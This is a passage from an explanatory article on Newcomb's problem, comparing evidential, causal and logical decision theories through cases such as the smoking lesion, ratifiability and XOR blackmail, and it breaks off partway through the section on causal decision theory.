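# Logical decision theories and the problem of conditioning on a choice in Newcomb-like problems

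## Newcomb's problem and the gap in the expected-utility formula

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and it exposed a gap in the formula that decision theorists use to score an agent's options. The formula needs the probability of each outcome *if* the agent makes a given choice, and philosophers still disagree about what that "if" means. Evidential and causal decision theory give the two established readings. Logical decision theories are a newer family that took shape in proposals by Wei Dai in 2009 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2010. On these theories, an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her own decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts its output.

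According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the Californian physicist William Newcomb thought up the problem, and Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in the 1969 article, and the *Journal of Philosophy* later described the result as "Newcombmania".

In Newcomb's problem, a player faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before she came in, a predictor predicted her choice, put the million in the opaque box if and only if the prediction was one-boxing, and left. The predictor got 99% of similar past predictions right. The player knows all of this and cares only about the money.

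| | The predictor expected one-boxing | The predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses these numbers, which have become more or less standard. Nozick's own version differed slightly. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that both of his boxes were opaque, and that he gave the player "enormous confidence" in the predictor where later writers give a percentage.

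The percentage is ambiguous, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Suppose there are 10,000 players. The predictor expects 100 of them to one-box, and 99 do. It expects the other 9,900 to two-box, and 9,801 do. Each kind of prediction comes true 99% of the time. But 198 players one-boxed, and the predictor foresaw only 99 of them, so a one-boxer in this group has an even chance of finding the million. The standard reading rules this out by conditioning on the choice instead of the prediction. Given that the player one-boxes, the probability that the predictor expected it is 99%, and likewise if she two-boxes.

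Two short arguments support opposite choices. The first is that players who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both boxes nearly always leave with $1,000, so a player who wants money should take only the opaque box. The second is that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the player does now will change that. Either way, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so the player should take both. Philosophers have debated these arguments for more than 50 years and are not close to a consensus, according to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

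### Expected utility and its open place

In this literature, probability usually means an agent's degree of confidence in something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the simplest approach is to count one dollar as one unit of utility. The expected utility of an option is a weighted average, found by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the products. The standard rule is to choose an option with the highest expected utility.

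The probabilities have to vary with the option. Both the textbook chapter and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* show why with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort either way, so she may as well enjoy herself.

The mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. In the chapter's example, passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has not, while failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The expected utility of studying is therefore 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study. If she had used a single probability of passing for both options, not studying would have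 scored higher, whatever that probability was.

So the formula needs a conditional inside it. For an act a, with a sum that runs over every possible outcome o:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(if a, then o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P(if a, then o) is the probability of the decision conditional. Almost everyone in the debate accepts the formula in this form, but they disagree about how to calculate P(if a, then o). Yudkowsky writes in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* that the central question of decision theory is how to condition one's probabilities on one's possible decisions.

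In the exam example, the student should study whether "if" is read as evidence or as cause, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. The difference matters in Newcomb's problem, where the player's choice is excellent evidence about what the opaque box contains but has no effect on it.

Schmidtz and Wright show the consequence by setting out the game in two tables. The first has one column for each prediction, like the one above. Suppose the player assigns the same probability p to the million being there whichever option she considers. One-boxing scores 1,000,000p and two-boxing scores 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing scores $1,000 more whatever p is. The second table has one column for "the predictor is right" and another for "the predictor is wrong". The first column now has a probability of 99% whichever option she considers. One-boxing scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000,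 and two-boxing scores 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

Both tables describe the same game with the same payoffs. They differ in whether the player holds fixed the contents of the box or the accuracy of the predictor while she compares her options. According to the textbook chapter, the whole disagreement between evidential and causal decision theorists is about what to hold fixed. Both camps want the columns of the table to be independent of the acts. By independence, evidential theorists mean that learning of the act should not change the probability of any column, while causal theorists mean that the act should not affect which column is actual.

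(The 99% itself matters much less than one might think. On the second way of reckoning, one-boxing comes out ahead as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. Schmidtz and Wright use 90% and the textbook chapter 95%, and the dispute is the same.)

### "If he did not" and "if he had not"

Ordinary English already has more than one "if", and philosophers like to show this with a pair of sentences about Lee Harvey Oswald, the man who shot President Kennedy. Shortened a little, the pair that Yudkowsky gives is:

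- If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

Grammarians call the first conditional indicative and the second subjunctive. The first is close to certain because somebody shot Kennedy, so anyone who learns that it was not Oswald will conclude that it was someone else. The second is doubtful. To assess it, Yudkowsky explains, one imagines the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes that decision, and works out what follows. Unless a second gunman was waiting, Kennedy most likely survives the day. A person can therefore consistently give the first sentence a probability near 1 and the second a probability near 0.

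Let O stand for "Oswald shot Kennedy" and K for "somebody else shot Kennedy". The first probability is P(K | ¬O), the conditional probability of K given that O is false. The second is P(¬O □→ K), where A □→ B means "if A were true, B would be true".

The same thing happens with the boxes. Suppose a player has taken only the opaque box and found the million in it. A friend who has not yet heard how she chose can say, with 99% confidence, that if she took both boxes, the opaque one was empty. But on the causal interpretation, if she *had* taken both, she would have left with $1,001,000, because the million was already there.

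A logical decision theorist also asks what would have happened, but gets a different answer because he supposes that the player's way of deciding had produced the other choice, instead of changing only her act and holding the prediction fixed. A good predictor would have foreseen that choice and left the box empty, so the player would have had $1,000. This reading is subjunctive, like the causal one, but gives the same payoff as the indicative one, so the grammatical contrast alone cannot distinguish all three theories.

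The Oswald sentences show that the choice between indicative and subjunctive conditionals matters. They don't show which kind belongs in the expected-utility formula. A detective asking who fired wants the indicative, but it takes further argument to show which kind a person deciding how to act wants.

The foundations of decision theory do not seem to settle the choice between causal and evidential decision theory. Decision theorists often introduce probability and utility through a representation theorem, which starts from constraints on an agent's preferences among acts. One such constraint is transitivity, which requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The theorem then shows that for any agent who meets the constraints, there exist a probability function and a utility function whose expected utilities agree with her preferences. The philosopher James Joyce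 proved a very general theorem of this kind in 1999. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it yields either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probability in the formula.

So the theorem leaves the gap open. Evidential and causal theorists can agree on the utilities and on the rule for averaging them, and still differ in what they suppose when they consider an option. The theorem also implies that neither side can win the argument just by pointing out that its agents have orderly preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares apply Joyce's theorem to functional decision theory, their own logical decision theory. This requires well-behaved probabilities for "if my decision procedure had this output", and Yudkowsky concedes that work on an exact algorithm for them is unfinished.

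### What makes a problem Newcomb-like

Newcomb's problem matters even though nobody will ever meet its predictor, because its structure appears in other problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essential feature is that an inferior act correlates with a good state that it does nothing to bring about. This description assumes that one-boxing is inferior, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky's definition is more neutral. It counts a problem as Newcomb-like when the agent's decision can correlate with events outside her that her act does not physically cause. The definition should also require that those events affect her payoff, since otherwise the correlation would make no difference to her.

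The correlation can also come from similarity between agents rather than from a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two psychological twins in separate rooms who must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the four payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are fundamentally the same.

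The correlation can also come from a common cause. Schmidtz and Wright retell a case of this sort from Nozick. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not. The disease is genetically linked to an academic bent. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but choosing athletics would be evidence that he is Tom's son and safe from the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to pick a career on those grounds, since nothing Joe does can change who his father was.

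Anyone who one-boxes and also thinks that Joe should follow his preference has to explain how the two cases differ. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can, at least for a similar medical example, because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and an arterial lesion does not. Causal decision theorists see no difference that matters, because the act doesn't change the good or bad fact in either case. Much of the dispute over logical decision theories is about whether this difference matters.

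In a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, Jack Spencer suggests that realistic Newcomb-like cases might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Yudkowsky also opens with the example of elections. One vote almost never changes a result, but a voter who reasons like thousands of others has some reason to ask what happens if all of them reach the same conclusion.

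The three families of answer fill the open place in the formula as follows.

| Family | What the agent supposes when she considers an option | Verdict on Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | She learns, as news, that she takes it | One box |
| Causal decision theory | She takes it, and only what the act causes changes | Two boxes |
| Logical decision theories | Her decision procedure has that output, wherever it runs or someone predicts it | One box |

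The first row gives the standard form of evidential decision theory, which some of its defenders have refined so that it leads to two-boxing. Other evidential theorists agree with logical theorists on one-boxing, so distinguishing their views requires other problems.

Professional philosophers remain split. Of the 1,785 who took part in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the most recent, 714 skipped the question about Newcomb's problem or did not know it well enough to answer. Among the 1,071 who did answer, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 39% accepting or leaning towards two boxes, 31% one box, and 31% some other response (a few people endorsed more than one answer). Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one, according to the analysis *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Each person in that group counts for about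 two percentage points, but the margin is wide. Because the survey asked only about boxes, its one-boxers may include evidential theorists, logical theorists and people with no theory at all.

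## Evidential decision theory treats the choice as news

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey filled the open place in the expected-utility formula with ordinary conditional probability. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the book that gave evidential decision theory (EDT) its standard form, the value of an act a is

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given a, which is P(o and a) divided by P(a). It is how confident the agent would be of o if she learned only that she was going to do a. Jeffrey called the total the "desirability" of a, and he applied it to any proposition, whether or not the agent can make it true. In a later chapter, *Decision*, he remarks that a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one without any influence on the weather. An agent who follows EDT picks, from the propositions she can make true, the one that would be the best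 news. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who has defended the theory in two books, states the rule in *Evidential Decision Theory* as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

In Newcomb's problem, learning that she will take one box would make the player 99% confident that the million is there, and learning that she will take both would make her 99% confident that it isn't. The formula therefore gives the same scores as the earlier table of right and wrong predictions, 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, and an evidential agent takes one box. (At one point Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing, which is a slip.)

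The 50.05% threshold comes from comparing the two scores. Let p₁ be the probability that the million is there given that she one-boxes, and p₂ the probability that it is there given that she two-boxes. One-boxing scores 1,000,000p₁ and two-boxing scores 1,000,000p₂ + 1,000, so one-boxing scores higher when p₁ − p₂ > 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, with accuracy q, then p₁ = q and p₂ = 1 − q, and the condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0.001, or q > 0.5005. In general, the threshold is one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one. If the large prize is big enough relative to the small one, a predictor hardly better than chance is enough to create the problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) also makes this point.

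### The case for leaving causation out

Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) opens with "Causality is a pointless superstition." He sets out to defend only the claim that it is pointless. He grants that causes and effects exist, and asks whether an agent's beliefs about them should play any special part in her decisions. In his view, an option matters for what it indicates, and it can indicate a good outcome by causing it or by being a symptom of it.

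One argument for this view is that it needs fewer concepts. Everyone in the debate uses conditional probabilities, but causal theorists also need an account of causal influence. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts avoiding such a hard-to-define notion as an advantage of EDT, and cites Bertrand Russell, who wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. EDT also needs fewer kinds of data. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), one can apply it by watching similar agents face the same problem, recording what they saw, did and received, and averaging the results for each choice. Causal decision theory also requires data on what happens when someone intervenes.

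Wolfgang Schwarz, a causal theorist who wrote the textbook just mentioned, agrees in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality* that EDT is conceptually simpler and that this counts in its favour. But he denies that causal decision theory needs a metaphysics of causation. His preferred version is based on what would be the case if the agent chose A, and he thinks causal notions may turn out to be only a rough first gloss on this.

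Under EDT, the player also doesn't have to decide which table's columns are right. The two tables for Newcomb's problem gave opposite answers when she used the same column probabilities for both acts. If she makes each column's probability conditional on the act, both tables give 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing.

Ahmed's most distinctive argument is about betting. A two-boxer agrees that the predictor is probably right and would put money on it, yet she leaves that confidence out when she chooses between the boxes. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes a case that Ahmed built to exploit this. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening the box, the player must bet on the prediction. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A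 bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

| Boxes taken, then bet | The predictor expected one-boxing | The predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

With the clear box empty, a causal agent has no reason to prefer taking one box or both, so she may take both. She then bets that the predictor was right, since she thinks it probably was, and ends up with $25. She could have had $75 for certain by taking one box and betting "wrong". Two-boxers say that a one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes, whatever the prediction was. Ahmed argues that the same complaint now applies to them. Weirich replies that an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her, so a standard for single choices need not extend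 to a sequence. That is consistent, but it means that "you would have had more either way" counts against a single choice but not against a pair of choices.

In another of Ahmed's cases, Alice believes that the past determines what she does. She can take one of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet. The first bet pays $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second pays $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Either way, the first bet leaves her $9 better off than the second, so a causal agent takes it. But if she takes it, the proposition is false, as she could have foreseen, and she loses $1. An evidential agent takes the second bet and wins $1. Ahmed thinks most people will side with the evidential agent. Causal theorists answer that Alice's case is a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor,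 and that they two-box there as well.

### The smoking lesion and managing the news

The standard objection to EDT uses a medical case. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that the two are correlated only because a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, people with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She has to decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

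If smoking is as reliable a sign of cancer as two-boxing is of an empty box, the numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Refraining scores 990,000 and smoking scores 11,000, so an evidential agent refrains. But she knows that refraining does nothing for her health, and that she would enjoy smoking whether or not she has the lesion.

According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, tobacco companies in the 1950s promoted a story of this kind about a gene, assuming that customers who believed it would keep smoking. The evidential formula implies that those customers should have quit, just as if smoking were the cause.

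David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news", a phrase that Soares and Levinstein (2017) take up in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The agent gives up something she wants in order to receive a good sign of a fact that is already settled. An exercise in the textbook shows that she will even pay to avoid information. Suppose the predictor threatens to show a Newcomb player what is in the opaque box unless she hands over $100,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice will then give her no further evidence about the contents. Knowing this, she expects $11,000 if she looks and $890,000 if she pays and then takes one box unseen, so she pays.

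### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells argued that a careful evidential agent would smoke after all. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) reconstructs his argument for the lesion case as follows. Let C be the lesion, A the act of smoking, and T a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

1. A rational agent acts on her beliefs and desires, so the lesion can make her smoke only by way of them. Given T, it makes no further difference: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
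2. She knows her own beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1 and T drops out: P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
3. Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A). Smoking tells her nothing new about the lesion.
4. Smoking was a sign of cancer only because it was a sign of the lesion, so it is no longer a sign of cancer either.

The agent's craving is evidence that she will get cancer, and she has already noticed it, so choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence. The probability of cancer is therefore the same whether or not she smokes, and smoking scores $1,000 more than abstaining.

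A worked example in *Decision* shows how large the effect can be. Jeffrey starts from a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher wanted people to take seriously in 1959, that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Jeffrey gives the smoker a 30% chance of having the bad form of the gene. Of people with the bad form, 90% smoke and 20% get cancer. Of those with the good form, 50% smoke and 1% get cancer. A smoker who doesn't know which form she has puts her risk of cancer at 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits, and quitting is 1.8 units better on Jeffrey's utility scale. If she learned that she had the bad form, her risk would be 20% whatever she did, and continuing would be 4.2 units better. If she learned that she had the good form, continuing would be 4.96 units better. So she prefers to quit, even though she knows that she would prefer to continue if she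 learned which form she had, whichever it was.

The tickle defence takes its name from a fanciful version of Newcomb's problem, in which the player feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. Real players feel no such tickle, but Eells thought that full knowledge of their own beliefs and desires (a "metatickle") would have the same effect. If he was right, the player's choice is no evidence about the opaque box, and an evidential agent takes both boxes.

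This last step assumes that the only facts about the player that affect the prediction are the beliefs and desires she knows she has. Suppose the predictor is instead right 99% of the time even among players whose beliefs and desires match hers. Then her choice still gives her evidence about the prediction after she has examined her own beliefs and desires, so she one-boxes. This is consistent with Ahmed's position, which uses the tickle defence in medical cases but still favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

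The lesion case looks weak as an objection to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, concede that the case is unfair. It requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires and believes in a correlation that wouldn't exist among people like her, since in a population of evidential agents who refrain, nobody smokes, with or without the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to drop the example, although their own theory gives the verdicts most people want, to smoke and to one-box.

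### Ratifiability

Jeffrey's own repair, from the 1983 edition of his book, is that the agent should judge her options by the probabilities she expects to have once she has made up her mind. The repair does not mention common causes. An act a is ratifiable if, supposing she has decided on it, no other act looks better, that is, if EU(a | she decides on a) ≥ EU(b | she decides on a) for every alternative b.

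The test assumes that she can imagine deciding on one thing and then doing another, and that the prediction follows the decision rather than the movement of her hand. In Newcomb's problem it gives these values:

| Having decided on | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If the agent has decided on one box, she is 99% sure of the million and would do better to take the $1,000 as well, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable, while two-boxing is. The ratifiability test therefore reverses the original evidential verdict, as Eells's defence does, and it also lets the agent smoke.

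Jeffrey later gave up the test in this form, writing in *Decision* that it "proved to break down in certain cases". There he let the agent's probabilities change while she deliberates. Suppose the player and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn, which contains an unknown mixture of tickets marked 1 and 2. The urn stands for whatever the predictor detects in the player's character. At first the player thinks every mixture is equally likely. If her ticket is a 1, the chance that the predictor's is also a 1 is two thirds, and if hers is a 2, that chance is one third. The gap between p₁ and p₂ is one third, far above 0.001, so one-boxing looks better.

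As she deliberates, she learns which way she leans, and the surer she is of what she will do, the less she learns from doing it. Suppose her opinion of the urn shifts as if she had seen t tickets in a row drawn from it, all marked 2. The gap is then 1/(t + 3), which falls below 0.001 once t passes 997, and two-boxing then looks better. By symmetry, the same happens if she leans towards one box.

Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger have built fuller models of this kind, in which the probability of an act rises in proportion to its advantage in expected utility. Khan reports that in Huttegger's version, evidential deliberation ends with the agent deciding to take both boxes. Khan also proves that the model doesn't make evidential and causal agents agree in every problem, because in some problems the result depends on exactly how self-knowledge grows during deliberation.

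An evidentialist who adopts these refinements and two-boxes can no longer cite the wealth of one-boxers as a reason to accept her theory. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) judge such refinements largely unsuccessful so far and offer their own case in which they think the refinements fail.

### XOR blackmail

In the usual version of that case, a woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether it is true. A predictor with a perfect reputation for honesty finds out, and also predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it because exactly one of two things is true: either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. ("XOR", for "exclusive or", is the logician's name for "exactly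 one of the two".) Otherwise the predictor sends nothing. There are four possibilities:

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 |

Given that she has received the letter, the house is certainly free of termites and she loses $1,000 if she pays, whereas it certainly has termites and she loses $1,000,000 if she refuses. An evidential agent compares these losses and pays.

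Her payment doesn't affect whether she has termites, and the table shows how much her willingness to pay costs her. If r is the probability of termites, a person who would refuse expects to lose r × $1,000,000. A person who would pay expects to lose an additional (1 − r) × $1,000, because she gets a letter and pays whenever her house has no termites. In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, the victim is an artificial agent that trades shares. It sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer wants $100 million. An agent that refuses expects to lose $0.6 million, and one that pays expects to lose $100.2 million.

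Soares and Levinstein prefer this case to the smoking lesion because they hold that it is immune to the tickle defence. The lesion shapes the agent's desires, so she can learn the bad news by introspection, but termites don't affect her desires. Paying and termites are uncorrelated before the letter comes, and the correlation appears only because the predictor sends the letter in just two of the four cases. So however well she knows herself, learning that she pays would still rule termites out. Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratification doesn't help either, since she pays even if she knows she is going to pay.

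All this assumes that the prediction matches what she actually does, whatever she had wanted or decided beforehand. Eells and Jeffrey reached two-boxing by assuming otherwise, which also allows an evidential agent to refuse. Suppose the prediction instead matches her decision. If she has decided to pay, the letter means that her house is sound, and she would save $1,000 by refusing at the last moment, so paying isn't ratifiable. If she has decided to refuse, the house has termites and paying would only add $1,000 to the bill, so refusing is ratifiable. The tickle defence gives the same result if the prediction depends only on beliefs and desires that she knows she has. XOR blackmail is therefore a problem mainly for evidentialists who one-box.

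Evidential decision theorists can accept the verdict and pay. Among people who open such a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, and a one-boxer already thinks that this sort of comparison should guide a choice. Alternatively, they can keep the evidential formula but have the agent use it to choose a rule for answering letters before she has seen one. The probability of termites is then r whichever rule she picks, and refusing costs (1 − r) × $1,000 less on average. This second reply applies evidential reasoning without first taking account of what the agent has observed, so it gives up part of Jeffrey's theory, in which she uses all the evidence she has when she acts.

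### Probabilities for one's own acts

The evidential formula divides by P(a), so it is undefined for any act the agent is certain she won't do. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this is serious in a deterministic world, where a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every act but one. Yudkowsky and Soares write the formula so that the agent ignores such acts. An agent who is certain that she will take a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill then can't evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1. They credit Wolfgang Spohn with observing in 1977 that, with extreme enough starting probabilities, an evidential agent can end up doing anything.

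One technical way out is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division, so that P(o | a) has a value even when P(a) is zero. Jeffrey does this for the smoking gene in a note to *Decision*, where the probability of cancer given the bad form of the gene stays at 20% even for someone certain she has the good form. A more common answer is that nobody should be completely certain of her own acts, because a cosmic ray might always strike her brain and make her do something else.

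Yudkowsky and Soares turn that answer into a new problem. An agent must choose between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her choose the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, in which case she would lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, and her belief about herself turns out to be true.

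The agent's belief is odd, and an evidentialist can fairly ask where she got it. If she had started out believing that she almost always takes the $100, then taking the $1 would have been evidence of a cosmic ray. She would have taken the $100, and her belief would have been just as accurate. But the formula gives her no way to get from the belief that leads her to take the $1 to the one that leads her to take the $100. A causal agent takes the $100 with either belief, because she doesn't think that reaching for the larger bill causes cosmic rays.

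Spohn and Isaac Levi concluded, more radically, that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. One argument for this comes from betting. If a person's confidence in rain is 0.3, she should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. But if a ticket is worth a dollar if she raises her hand, she can buy it and raise her hand, so the price she is willing to pay reflects what she intends to do, not how confident she is. Levi added that treating an act as open means leaving the matter to one's own choice, and that predicting the choice at the same time defeats the purpose of deliberating.

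The betting argument may show only that bets are a poor way to measure an agent's confidence about her own acts. People have opinions about what they are likely to do, and they plan around them. EDT could also work without probabilities for the agent's own acts, since it needs only the probabilities of outcomes given acts. An agent can still bet that the million is there, on terms that cancel the bet unless she one-boxes. Banning act probabilities would be a bigger problem for the models of Skyrms and Huttegger, which track how those probabilities change.

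Jeffrey stood somewhere between these positions. In *Decision* he lets acts have probabilities, and he expects them to move as the agent deliberates, since one act ends up with a probability near 1. But he came to doubt Newcomb's problem itself. If the predictor is right 99% of the time given either choice, and also 99% of the time given either prediction, it follows by simple algebra that the player must think herself equally likely to take one box or two, however long she deliberates. The standard version avoids this by fixing only the probabilities given her choice. Jeffrey thought that those should not stay fixed either, because in the urn example they move closer together as she gets to know herself. He concluded that a person in a real case of this kind has no decision to make and is finding out what she is already like. He compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's staircase, which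 makes sense step by step but not as a whole.

Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of subjective probability, held that a rational agent must not treat the acts she is considering as evidence about the past. If he was right, even an unrefined evidential agent would take both boxes. Ahmed devotes the last chapter of his 2014 book to rejecting this view, and in his later book he writes that a person's decision-making is as open to outside influence as her digestion. On his view, she is part of the world she is reasoning about and has no good reason to ignore the evidence her own choice gives her about it.

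## Causal decision theory counts only what the choice brings about

Causal decision theorists can agree that a person's choice is evidence about her past, but they deny that this evidence gives her a reason to choose one way or the other. They think she should consider what each option would bring about and treat everything else as given. Versions of causal decision theory (CDT) differ in how they express "would bring about" in the expected-utility formula.

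### Four ways to write the causal "if"

The first version appeared in a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker proposed to replace the conditional probability in the formula with the probability of a conditional. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked out the proposal and made it public:

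EU(a) = Σₒ P(a □→ o) × U(o)

The conditional a □→ o means "if she were to do a, o would result". It is subjunctive, like the second Oswald sentence, and philosophers call it a counterfactual. On Stalnaker's account, it is true if o holds in the nearest possible world in which she does a, meaning the one most like the actual world.

Much then depends on what counts as near. Suppose a player is about to take both boxes, and someone asks what would have happened if she had taken one. A natural answer is that the predictor would have foreseen it and put the million in. This counterfactual "backtracks", because it reasons from a different present to a different past that would explain it. People often talk this way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who can truly say that if he had got up at 6 a.m. instead of 8, he would have gone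 to bed at 10 p.m. instead of midnight.

But rising at six doesn't cause anyone to have gone to bed earlier, and a person deciding what to do wants to know what her act would cause. Lewis therefore ruled out backtracking. On his standard reading, the nearest world where someone acts differently matches the actual world until shortly before the act. A "small miracle" then occurs, such as the firing of a neuron that did not actually fire, and after that events follow the usual laws. *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of one of Ahmed's papers, illustrates this with Richard Nixon and the button on his washing machine. In the nearest world where he presses it, the past is the same, a neuron in his brain fires, and his clothes are ready an hour later.

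In Newcomb's problem the miracle comes after the predictor has left, so the box has the same contents whichever choice one imagines. If backtracking were allowed, the same formula would favour taking only one box. *Two-boxing is irrational* grants that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate that their conditional doesn't backtrack. That stipulation settles what their formula means, but they still need an argument that a rational person should follow it.

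The formula also assumes that there is always a fact about what would have resulted. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong without one, using a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so that the bettor loses either $99 or $100. If there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, then "she would lose $99" and "she would lose $100" are both false. Both therefore get probability zero, and the bet scores zero, the same as declining it, even though it always loses money.

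Lewis avoided the problem in 1981 with what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what she does now. It can specify chances instead of definite results, for example that the coin would have a 50% chance of heads if she bet. His formula is:

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) × U(a and K)

The weight P(K) is her unconditional confidence in K. An evidential theorist can use the same hypotheses but would weight them by P(K | a), so the two theories differ only in whether the weights are conditional on a. Brian Skyrms used the same kind of sum, with K standing for all the relevant factors outside the agent's influence.

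James Joyce, like Howard Sobel before him, works with the agent's probabilities for whole possible worlds. To suppose that she does a, each world w hands its probability to the world or worlds that would result if she did a there. Philosophers call this operation imaging. If w^a(o) is the probability that o would result from doing a in world w, then

P^a(o) = Σ_w P(w) × w^a(o), and EU(a) = Σₒ P^a(o) × U(o)

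Suppose a Newcomb player thinks that she is equally likely to take one box or two and that the predictor is 99% accurate. The table compares what she should believe if she learns that she takes both boxes with what she should believe if she causally supposes that she does.

| Possible world | Her probability now | On learning that she takes both | On causally supposing that she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
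| One box, million there | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| One box, no million | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |
| Both boxes, no million | 49.5% | 99% | 50% |

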